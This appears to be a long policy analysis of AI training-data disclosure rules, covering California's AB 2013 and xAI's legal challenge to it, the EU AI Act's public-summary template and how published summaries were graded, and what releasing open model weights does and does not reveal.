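5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning facts about groups of consumers without their identities
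9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real data

Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them in a word or two. The law does not define "high-level summary", and the law firm Goodwin, in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), found no official guidance on how much detail is enough. The law applies to small companies too, and exempts only systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

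### From a description to a summary

Assembly member Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill in January 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), required "a description of each dataset" but listed only six points to cover. By late April, amendments had added most of the current topics, including the number of data points and the presence of personal data. Legislators then reduced the detail required, though the list stayed about the same length.

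| | Late April 2024 | June 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Description of each dataset | High-level summary of the datasets | High-level summary of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Number of data points | Number, or a general range | Number, or a general range |
| Content | Definition of each category, with sample values | Definition of each category, with sample values | Types of data points |
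| Cleaning | Description and purpose | Description and purpose | Whether any took place, and its purpose |
| Dates of use | First and last | First and last | First |
| Systems covered | AI | AI | Generative AI |

In *AB 2013* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed changing "description" to "high-level summary". The committee accepted that each item alone might not be a trade secret, but warned that competitors might combine the items to infer exactly which data a company had used. The same amendment replaced "each dataset" with "the datasets", which probably mattered as much, because a company with 400 datasets can now write one paragraph about all of them instead of 400 descriptions.

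The bill already allowed ranges in place of exact counts by the time the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in *AB 2013* (2024). The public lost little by this, since "10 to 20 trillion" is as useful to most readers as an exact figure. The later removal of sample values was more serious, because readers learn more about a dataset from a few real examples than from the word "images".

Restricting the law to generative AI left out some of the people it was meant to help. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers use AI to make hiring decisions and evaluate staff. Software that only scores or ranks people does not generate content, so its developers do not have to publish anything under AB 2013.

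### What each level of disclosure can answer

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into two kinds of documentation and three kinds of access.

- *Level 1a, dataset information*, covers the size of a dataset, its kinds of source, any personal, copyrighted or synthetic content, and how the developer processed it.
- *Level 1b, supply chain information*, covers when, how and from whom the developer obtained the data, under what licence and with whose consent, and who labelled it for what pay.
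- *Level 2a, membership access*, lets someone submit a document and learn whether the dataset includes it.
- *Level 2b, subset access*, opens part of the data, such as a sample, or the instructions that produced synthetic data.
- *Level 2c, full access*, opens everything the developer used to train, validate and test the model before release.

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose most of level 1a and some of level 1b, but not consent, contracts with data vendors or the pay of data workers. Shen and colleagues match each purpose that people give for data transparency to the lowest level that would serve it.

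| Purpose | Lowest level needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether a model's data include personal information at all | 1a and 1b | Yes |
| Learn whether the data include one's own name or likeness | 2a | No |
| Learn whether the data include one's own copyrighted work | 2a | No |
| Learn whether the data contain the questions of a test later used to grade the model | 2a | No |
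| Judge whether the data represent the population | 2b or 2c | No |
| Avoid products that rely on underpaid data workers | 1b | No |

The Senate committee hoped that disclosure would help people identify and reduce bias, but even full access to the data might help less than it hoped. A developer can give extra weight to examples from a minority group, so a model trained on unrepresentative data may still perform well for that group. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Someone worried about bias would usually learn more by testing the finished system.

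### An illustrator asks about her drawing

Copyright questions are different because they are about the training data themselves. Suppose an illustrator drew a fox in a yellow raincoat for a children's book in 2019. An image generator now produces foxes that closely resemble hers, and she wants to know whether its developer trained it on her drawing.

At level 1a she could learn that the company used billions of images, some of them under copyright, and at level 1b that it collected pictures from public websites between 2018 and 2023. Her publisher's website was public in those years, so the company may have taken her drawing from it, but she could have guessed that beforehand. A sample at level 2b would help only if it happened to include her drawing. If the company published 10,000 images chosen at random from two billion, the chance of that would be one in 200,000, and not finding the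 drawing would tell her almost nothing.

Membership access is the lowest level that answers her question. She uploads the drawing, and the company tells her whether it is in the training data. Full access would also answer it, but would give the public copies of everyone else's drawings and photographs, along with the company's most valuable secret. Each membership query reveals only one fact, but the company would have to build and run the search, and many queries together could expose much of the collection.

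She could probably believe a "yes", since a company has little reason to confess to something it did not do, but she could not easily check a "no". Even if she asks the generator for a fox in a yellow raincoat and gets a poor likeness, the company may have used her work, because a model can learn from a work, and even memorise it, without reproducing it on request. Statistical tests can compare how a model responds to examples it learned from and to others, but Shen and colleagues report that confirming that a single item was in an enormous dataset can still be difficult. Otherwise, she would have to check the company's reply against the training data, which she can't see.

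Better tools would require work in advance. An artist can hide a distinctive signal in her work before publishing it and later look for traces of it in a model's output, but this would not help with a drawing that has been online since 2019. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset before training, then prove that each training step used only those data. However, such proofs depend on exact matches, and a slightly altered copy of the artist's drawing would have a different fingerprint.

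### What counts as being in the data

Even an honest company with a complete archive might not know how to answer her. The dataset might not contain her file but might contain a smaller copy from a bookshop, a photograph of a child holding the open book, a fan's tracing, or synthetic images from another generator trained on the original. A search for the exact file would miss all of these, while a looser search would find them but also return other people's pictures of foxes in raincoats. The answer depends on how similar two items must be for one to count as a copy of the other. AB 2013 has no rule on this because it doesn't require companies to answer questions like hers.

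The same problem arises with text. In the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal court let the owners of works inspect OpenAI's training data. Shen and colleagues suggest that an inspector without technical training might search only for runs of words from a book, which would miss paraphrases, translations and versions with typing errors. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that language models can produce a passage word for word even when the training data contain none of the word sequences such a search would look for, because the models piece it together from fragments.

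This finding weakens two kinds of evidence. A developer could pass the inspector's search while still using the book's content, and a plaintiff who gets a model to recite a page has not proved that the page was in the data. Shen and colleagues recommend research into definitions that give a probability of use instead of a yes or no. A probability would be more accurate, but an illustrator deciding whether to pay a lawyer might not find "62% likely" much easier to act on.

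### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published

The developers' statements do not go beyond level 1. The shortest that is available in full, OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI names four broad sources: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the amount at "trillions of tokens" (a token is a fragment of a word, or the equivalent in images or sound). It began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The data include material that "may be protected by copyright" and may include personal information.

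Google's statement is similarly brief. According to Shen and colleagues, it covers every generative AI service the company offers, from advertising and search to YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. Google says its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". It is more definite than OpenAI about people's data, saying that some of its datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both.

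Anthropic went through the twelve topics one by one. Goodwin notes that the company disclosed its use of a general-purpose web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, whereas OpenAI did not explain how it gathers public data. Anthropic also described some steps for protecting privacy, but neither company named any datasets.

In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston calls Anthropic's statement the most detailed among its peers but still thinks it breaks the law. Anthropic gave the amount of data as "billions of tokens", though Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Johnston suspects the real figure is at least 10,000 times larger than the phrase suggests. For the period of collection, Anthropic referred readers to the documents that accompany each model. Johnston found no such period in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then the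 newest public model, and found no date when the data was first used in either that document or the statement.

Johnston also objects that Anthropic did not mention the printed books it bought and scanned, or the pirated collections that came to light in litigation. The second objection is strong only if those collections helped to train a model released since 2022, which downloading them does not prove. But the episode does show where detailed knowledge of training data has come from so far. Lawsuits forced out the names of particular collections, and the summaries have not added any. (Johnston's claim that AI wrote Anthropic's document rests mainly on a detection program, and matters less than what the document leaves out.)

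A company that describes its sources as "publicly available data" can argue that this is a high-level summary, and a court might agree, which would mean the law itself has a specification gap. But the law explicitly requires the date of first use, so if Anthropic left it out, as Johnston found, the omission is an enforcement gap.

### Who can enforce the law

AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. The Assembly committee expected enforcement under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state's attorney general sue over unlawful business practices. The newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures. The department's staff would have to find each statement on the developer's website and compare documents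 that follow no common format, whereas the EU has issued a template.

Private lawsuits are possible but unattractive. Shen and colleagues explain that a plaintiff must have lost money because of the failure to disclose. The illustrator would have to show that the company's silence about copyright cost her money; showing that it trained on her fox would not be enough. If she won, she could get a court order against the company or her money back, but no penalty. A copyright claim would usually offer her more.

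Developers have an incentive to be vague. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of AB 2013, while a frank statement could help copyright owners and privacy regulators bring much larger claims. Johnston mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over its training data. A court would have to find 600,000 violations at $2,500 each to reach that sum. The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations. If a missing summary counts as one violation, the penalty is trivial for a large company, but if every Californian user counts separately, it could be enormous. A vague summary is safer for a company than either a frank one or none at all, because it makes a lawsuit over non-compliance harder to win and gives copyright owners little to use.

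Even a determined attorney general would struggle to prove that a summary was false, because nobody can tell from a model's answers how many data points it learned from or whether a licence covered them. An investigator would need the company's records and the expertise to read them, and Shen and colleagues doubt that existing consumer and privacy agencies have enough AI specialists. Complaints from data vendors, workers or competitors may be the most likely way to uncover a false statement.

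Food labels suggest what happens when many companies disclose and few officials check. Standard nutrition labels spread in the United States after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed them in 1973. The FDA shares responsibility for labels with the Department of Agriculture, and the Federal Trade Commission handles deceptive advertising. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no right to sue under federal law, but competitors do. In 2014, the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over how it marketed a pomegranate drink, while federal regulators were pursuing POM over its own health claims.

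Food labels are easier to check than the AI disclosures that Shen and colleagues compare them to. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, so anyone with a modest budget can expose a false label. No equivalent test exists for a chatbot's training data. However, there are far fewer large AI developers than food products, so an agency with access to their records could inspect every developer regularly.

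Food labels also show how producers can comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky for a company than declaring too little. People with the allergy then had fewer products to choose from. A developer has a similar reason to write that its data "may include personal information". The phrase protects the developer whether or not the data contain such information, and readers can't use it to compare products.

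### The challenge from xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak, and the Fifth by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, which takes its property without compensation. It also argued that the law is unconstitutionally vague because a company cannot know what it must disclose.

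In January 2026, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. According to Popular AI, he thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, meaning speech about a company's products, which states can regulate more freely than other speech. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the strict scrutiny xAI wanted, which would have required California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, that is not a ruling that the law is constitutional.

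The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold, the constitutional claims remain undecided, and developers must still publish their summaries.

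On trade secrets, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI's posted summary supports the state's position, because it names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and rivals would learn little from it. But xAI can answer that the law's term "high-level" has no clear limit and that the state might later demand more.

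California's two main arguments are also hard to reconcile. The state answers the trade-secret claim by stressing how general the summaries are, but to justify compelling speech it has to show that they are useful. The more general a summary is, the less it threatens a company's secrets and the less likely it is to help a customer. A summary could still be useful without revealing secrets if it contained facts that matter to customers but not to competitors, such as the date data collection ended. A central question in the case is whether the twelve topics mostly produce such facts.

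### Whether consumers can use the information

In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta told the appeals court that the law provides "important factual information that will help consumers decide" between AI products. The state argues that people can use this information to compare systems and to judge where biases or limitations might come from. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supports the law on broader grounds. It argues that large companies control what the public knows about systems that are becoming part of online life, and that people need the information as citizens as well as customers.

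According to Shen and colleagues, xAI contends that the law does not make clear how consumers would benefit, and that the company's competitors are the real beneficiaries. This fits the company's trade-secret claim, because an engineer at a rival firm can draw conclusions from a list of sources that a customer cannot. The California Chamber of Commerce objected on different grounds in 2024, arguing that a model trained on certain data will not necessarily perform well at a particular task.

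The Chamber is largely right about performance. A clinic choosing a chatbot for Spanish-speaking patients might want to know how much Spanish medical text each model was trained on. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose that figure, and the clinic would learn more by asking each chatbot fifty real questions. But no test of a chatbot's answers can show whether its developer paid for the books it used or had permission to use people's private messages. The best argument for the law is that customers who care about such things depend on disclosure to find out.

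Those customers would also need alternatives to choose from. Shen and colleagues observe that developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can, so a buyer who objects to unlicensed material may find no competitive product trained without it. They also expect full technical disclosures to overwhelm most people, and recommend writing them for journalists, researchers and campaign groups who can interpret them for others. In 2024 the campaign group Oakland Privacy had warned legislators that the right format would depend on whether the audience was engineers or the public. The law prescribes no format for either. A journalist ranking chatbots by their use of pirated books would first need the names of the datasets, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish any.

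## Training data in the EU: the public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office. California, by contrast, lets developers choose the form of their statements about training data. The EU requirement also covers free and open-source models, but models released before August 2025 are exempt until August 2027.

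The stated purpose is also more ambitious than California's aim of informing consumers. According to Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, "to exercise and enforce their rights". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists other intended recipients: people whose personal data were used to train a model, businesses that want to know whether the data are diverse enough for their product, researchers, and customers or rivals who suspect that a developer trained on their data or their models' output. A summary therefore serves its purpose only if someone with a claim can act on it.

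### What the template requires

The template has three parts, covering the model, its data sources and how the provider processed the data. The amount of detail depends on the source.

| Subject | What the provider must report |
|---|---|
| Model and data overall | Names and dates, kinds of data (text, images, audio, video), a size band for each, types of content, languages |
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
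| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names of the *crawlers* (programs that collect pages), their purpose and behaviour, dates, types of site, and a list of the main domain names |
| User data | Yes or no, and which of the provider's services supplied it |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, and which AI models produced it |
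| Other sources, such as scanned books | A description in prose |
| Processing | How the provider respected opt-outs by copyright holders and removed illegal content |

The size bands for text are very wide: below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times its bottom. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found that the highest band already includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion weights. The template also doesn't require companies to state what proportion of their data came from each source, so a company that licensed one photo archive ticks the same box as one that licensed nearly all its data.

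A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used, so at most 33 datasets can qualify for each kind of data. The threshold matters most for books. If a model learned from 20 trillion tokens of public text, including a pirated collection of 200,000 books at about 130,000 tokens each, the collection would come to 26 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the total. The provider would not have to name it or any other collection of that size, although pirated book collections have been at the centre of copyright lawsuits.

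The rule on scraped websites is the most useful part of the template for copyright holders. Providers must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each. A provider that scraped two million sites would name 200,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies need list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, so one that scraped the same two million sites could name just 1,000.

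It is also unclear how to rank the sites. Providers must do it "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the rule soon after the template came out. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) explains the difficulty. The group, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a rival template with separate lists for text, images and video. The official template allows a single combined list and doesn't specify whether to measure by file size, tokens or something else, so each provider can pick the measure that reveals least. If sites are ranked by tokens, text-heavy sites could crowd out the sources of pictures. If they are ranked by file size, video sites could crowd out text, because a few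 hundred hours of video take up more storage than a newspaper's entire written archive.

### Why a summary and not a list

The European Commission says the law does not allow it to require providers to identify individual works. The Act calls for a "summary", which Recital 107 describes as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

The Commission's second reason is trade secrets. It says it balanced the interests of rights holders against those of providers for each type of source. Licensed data need almost no disclosure because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know. Public datasets need more because their contents are already public. For scraped sites, the list of top domains is a compromise. The exact mix of sources and the way a provider selects and cleans its data stay confidential.

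The legal argument is sound but incomplete, because the same recital also makes enforcing rights a purpose of the summary, and a summary can serve that purpose only in part. Much of the specification gap therefore comes from the Act itself, and a better template could narrow it but not close it. The European Parliament has since called for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training", in a report quoted by *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of policy documents.

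An itemised list of that kind would be hard to produce. Copyright protects nearly every web page and photograph without registration, so the list would run to billions of entries, many with no identifiable owner. A search tool would be more practical. The Commission recommends something close to this, asking providers to tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain not listed in their summary. Compliance is voluntary, and the recommendation covers websites, not individual works.

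The trade-secret argument is weaker for domain names than for the data mix. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that the large developers all train on almost everything they can reach, so their lists would be nearly identical and competitors would learn nothing from them. Nobody can confirm this until several providers publish their lists. If it is true, the lists would still be useful to legislators, who could stop treating each company's data as a separate unknown and consider how to share the proceeds with the people who wrote the material.

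### Scoring the first five

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, built the first method for grading these documents. They split the template into its smallest pieces of information and wrote 242 metrics, such as "Is the provider name given?" and "Are specific versions of the datasets listed?" Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score.

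An evaluator scores each metric 1 if the entry is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies that score by a weight from 1 to 25. A metric on date format has a weight of 1, while the four metrics on the list of scraped domains have a weight of 25 each. The paper describes the overall scores as averages of section scores, but its figures fit the simpler rule in *Methodology* (2026), by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, which is to divide the total points by the maximum possible. Both totals exclude metrics that don't apply.

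By January 2026 they had found five documents to grade.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

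Apertus came first with a PDF that followed the template closely and marked the parts that did not apply. SmolLM3 lost points because its summary was an interactive web page that was hard to save, and because one answer on synthetic data was in the wrong field. Bielik's summary referred readers to outside papers for some datasets.

It was unclear whether Microsoft's Phi-4 file counted as a public summary under the AI Act. The file resembled the template but did not mention the Act, and no summary was due until 2027 because Microsoft had released the model in December 2024. The content was also poor. Where the template requires a yes or no on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

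Blankvoort and colleagues looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models since the duty began, but their technical documents included only a short passage on training data. The AI Office could not yet impose fines. The same three researchers argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that well-funded companies could hardly call the task too difficult when small open-source teams had managed it. That answers the objection about paperwork, though small open projects also have fewer secrets to keep and less to fear from lawsuits.

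### What a high score leaves open

The scores measure how well a provider filled in the form. When scoring correctness, the evaluators, who have no access to the training data, assume that entries are true unless the document contradicts itself. One person scored each summary and another reviewed the result with them, which catches slips but doesn't measure whether two people working separately would agree. The researchers chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the method with rights holders. Mozilla, which funded the study and employs Gahntz, had helped draft the stricter rival template.

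The two dimensions behind "usefulness" mostly measure whether readers can find, open and understand the entries, though the researchers define the term as whether people can act on the information. Bria, which scored 94.7%, reported that it trained only on licensed data. For such data, the template requires a company to confirm that it used it and state what kind it was. Bria did both and got full marks for that section, but a photographer whose agency had licensed her pictures to Bria would learn nothing about them from those answers.

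A provider with little to report can score well for the same reason. Apertus and SmolLM3 each got 100% for transparency on scraped data because their developers did no crawling of their own, so most of the 46 metrics in that section did not apply. Such models may still be trained on vast amounts of scraped text that someone else collected and the provider reports as public datasets. Under the published weights, a provider that does crawl and completes every entry in the section except the list of domains would still get 89% for transparency and 51% for usefulness.

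Even if the company behind the image generator fills in every field of the summary truthfully, what the illustrator learns about her drawing of the fox in a yellow raincoat depends on how the company obtained it.

| Route into the training data | What the summary contains | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A large public dataset | Its name and a link | She can search the dataset, though the company may have used only part of it |
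| A small public dataset | A general description | Nothing about her drawing |
| The company's crawler, from a major site | The site's name and the crawling dates | The company took material from the site, perhaps including hers |
| The company's crawler, from a minor site | No mention of the site | Nothing, unless the company answers a request |
| A licence from her publisher or an agency | "Yes" and "images" | Nothing, unless the publisher tells her |
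| A scanned copy of the book | A description in prose | Probably nothing about her book |

Only the first route gives her anything close to the membership access her question requires, because the dataset is public. Her publisher's website is unlikely to be among the largest sources for a model trained on billions of images. The Commission's reason for asking so little about licensed data also does not apply to her, since an agency she has never dealt with may have signed the licence. The lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) described the template in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

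A company that modifies someone else's model only has to describe the data it added in its public summary. SpeakLeash built Bielik on a Mistral model, so a novelist whose book was in Mistral's original data would have to look for it in Mistral's summary, which may not be due until 2027.

Other recipients get more from the summaries. Maynard found the entry on user data the most informative. OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on user data, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not. Someone choosing where to type private thoughts can use these answers, even without knowing how much of the training data came from users. A business can check which languages were in a model's training data.

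### From five documents to eighty

The large developers published their summaries around the time that enforcement began. On 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its powers, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 39 summaries. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, had graded 38 of them, typically giving a C for transparency and between a C and a D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none.

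| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

The ten summaries that earned B+ or better on both scores all came from smaller organisations, such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. In August the lab knew of one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax, and by December it had also graded documents from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

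The totals don't give a compliance rate, because Anthropic publishes a document for each model while Google covers whole families with one, and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Some models on that list may be variants that another summary legitimately covers. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether one was the base of the other. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its answers to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows a shared summary only for versions whose content would be identical, and requires updates when a provider trains on additional data that changes the answers. OpenAI's statement dates from September, so it can't show whether a later release was trained on new data.

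The summaries were hard to find and count, although providers must publish them visibly on their official website and wherever they distribute the model. The AI Accountability Lab found OpenAI's summary on a general help page about the AI Act, and came across pages from Google, Anthropic and Mistral largely by chance. Maynard had to extract SmolLM3's answers from the source code of a web app. An illustrator who had to check twenty image generators would probably give up before reading any of the summaries. No official register exists, though Blankvoort and colleagues have recommended that the AI Office create one.

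The most serious omission was the list of domains. The lab wrote in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires the main ones. Some providers, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. If a provider scraped sites for training and published no list, the problem is enforcement, because the rule is clear enough and the information exists.

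Other omissions the lab criticized are less clearly breaches. Most providers named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages they used. The template requires a name and a link but does not mention versions. The lab also objected that no summary named the sources at issue in current lawsuits, but the 3% threshold may permit some of those omissions. The lab's grading method also rewards optional details. A low grade is therefore good evidence that a summary is unhelpful, but weaker evidence that it is unlawful.

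### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. The office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them.

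A request for information is an early step, though the lab calls this an investigation into the summaries. Neither Euractiv nor Mätzler reports that the office has found a breach. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine for not replying. The office can also order changes to a summary or fine a provider for a breach.

The Commission says that the office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not examine whether particular works were in the data. The office could make a company publish the missing list of domains. For a dispute over one drawing, such as the illustrator's, the Commission refers rights holders to mediation and the courts.

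Within that limit, the office can demand the records behind an answer, which outside graders cannot do, and companies are legally obliged to supply them. It still needs a reason to suspect a particular answer, since a false "no" on licensed or user data looks the same on the form as a true one. Mätzler reports that the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models, so an engineer who knows what went into the data can now report it there.

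## The model itself: open weights and model cards

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Meta did this in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Each weight takes up two bytes, so the file is about 16 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop. The file contains every weight, but none has a label, and no line corresponds to a rule such as "refuse to help with burglary" or a fact such as the capital of Peru.

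*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computing systems, and a model like Llama has them to very different degrees.

### Three kinds of transparency in one download

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules a system uses to turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Creel considers only the opacity that remains without secrecy or lack of expertise, such as what a skilled researcher faces even with the whole file.

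A machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Llama's training algorithm is known. A program predicts the next token of a text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The learned algorithm is whatever the trained model does to get from a question about Peru's capital to the answer "Lima". Nobody wrote that algorithm, and publishing the weights doesn't provide a description of it.

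The code that runs the model is short enough for a programmer to follow. It multiplies lists of numbers by the weights, one layer after another. A map of an ordinary program's parts would show what each contributes, but a neural network's parts are too small, simple and numerous for that. Creel points out that someone could trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. A language model does too many calculations to trace by hand. Llama 3.1 8B performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take a person about 500 years at one per second. Following one path through a program also doesn't make the whole program transparent, because the other paths may be much harder to follow.

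Downloading a model makes the most difference to run transparency. A researcher who runs Llama on her own computer knows the exact version, the full input and the settings. She can record every intermediate number and repeat the run. Someone who uses the same model through a company's app may not know what instructions the company adds to each question, or whether it has replaced the model since last week.

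Run transparency also covers the data and how they were collected. Creel's example is software that uses the number of earlier arrests to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the police arrest some groups more often for the same crimes, neither the algorithm nor the code will show it. A language model has a training run as well as the runs in which people use it, and people can learn little about the training run from the weights.

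These definitions treat all three kinds as knowledge, so a release makes transparency possible but doesn't create it. Other writers treat transparency as a property of the system. Greif describes this ambiguity between knowledge and property in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Because of it, a developer can call a model transparent because everyone may inspect it, while a researcher calls the same model opaque because nobody understands it.

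### What comes with the weights

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights and the code needed to run them. A fully open project also publishes what is needed to make the model.

| Component | Weights-only release | Fully open project | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Run, test and adapt the model |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Yes | See how the program uses the weights |
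| Training code | No | Yes | See the learning procedure and its settings |
| Training data | No | Yes | Search for a document, a name or a test question |
| Logs and intermediate versions | No | Yes | Find out when an ability or a fault appeared |

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published all five for its OLMo language models. The Swiss developers of Apertus have done the same, and their data summary earned the highest grades. If the company behind the image generator had also published all five, the illustrator could search the training data for her fox in a yellow raincoat. If it had released only the weights, she would still have to rely on uncertain statistical tests.

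Retraining a model can be too expensive for most outsiders, even when its developer publishes the full recipe. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million hours of computing time on high-end graphics chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, repeating it would cost about $3 million. Outsiders are therefore more likely to use published data and logs to investigate a model than to rebuild it.

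### Should "open source" include the data?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system. For this they need the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the OSI calls "data information". That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must describe all the training data, including how they obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them, but do not have to release them. They must also list the datasets that others can get and say where to get each one.

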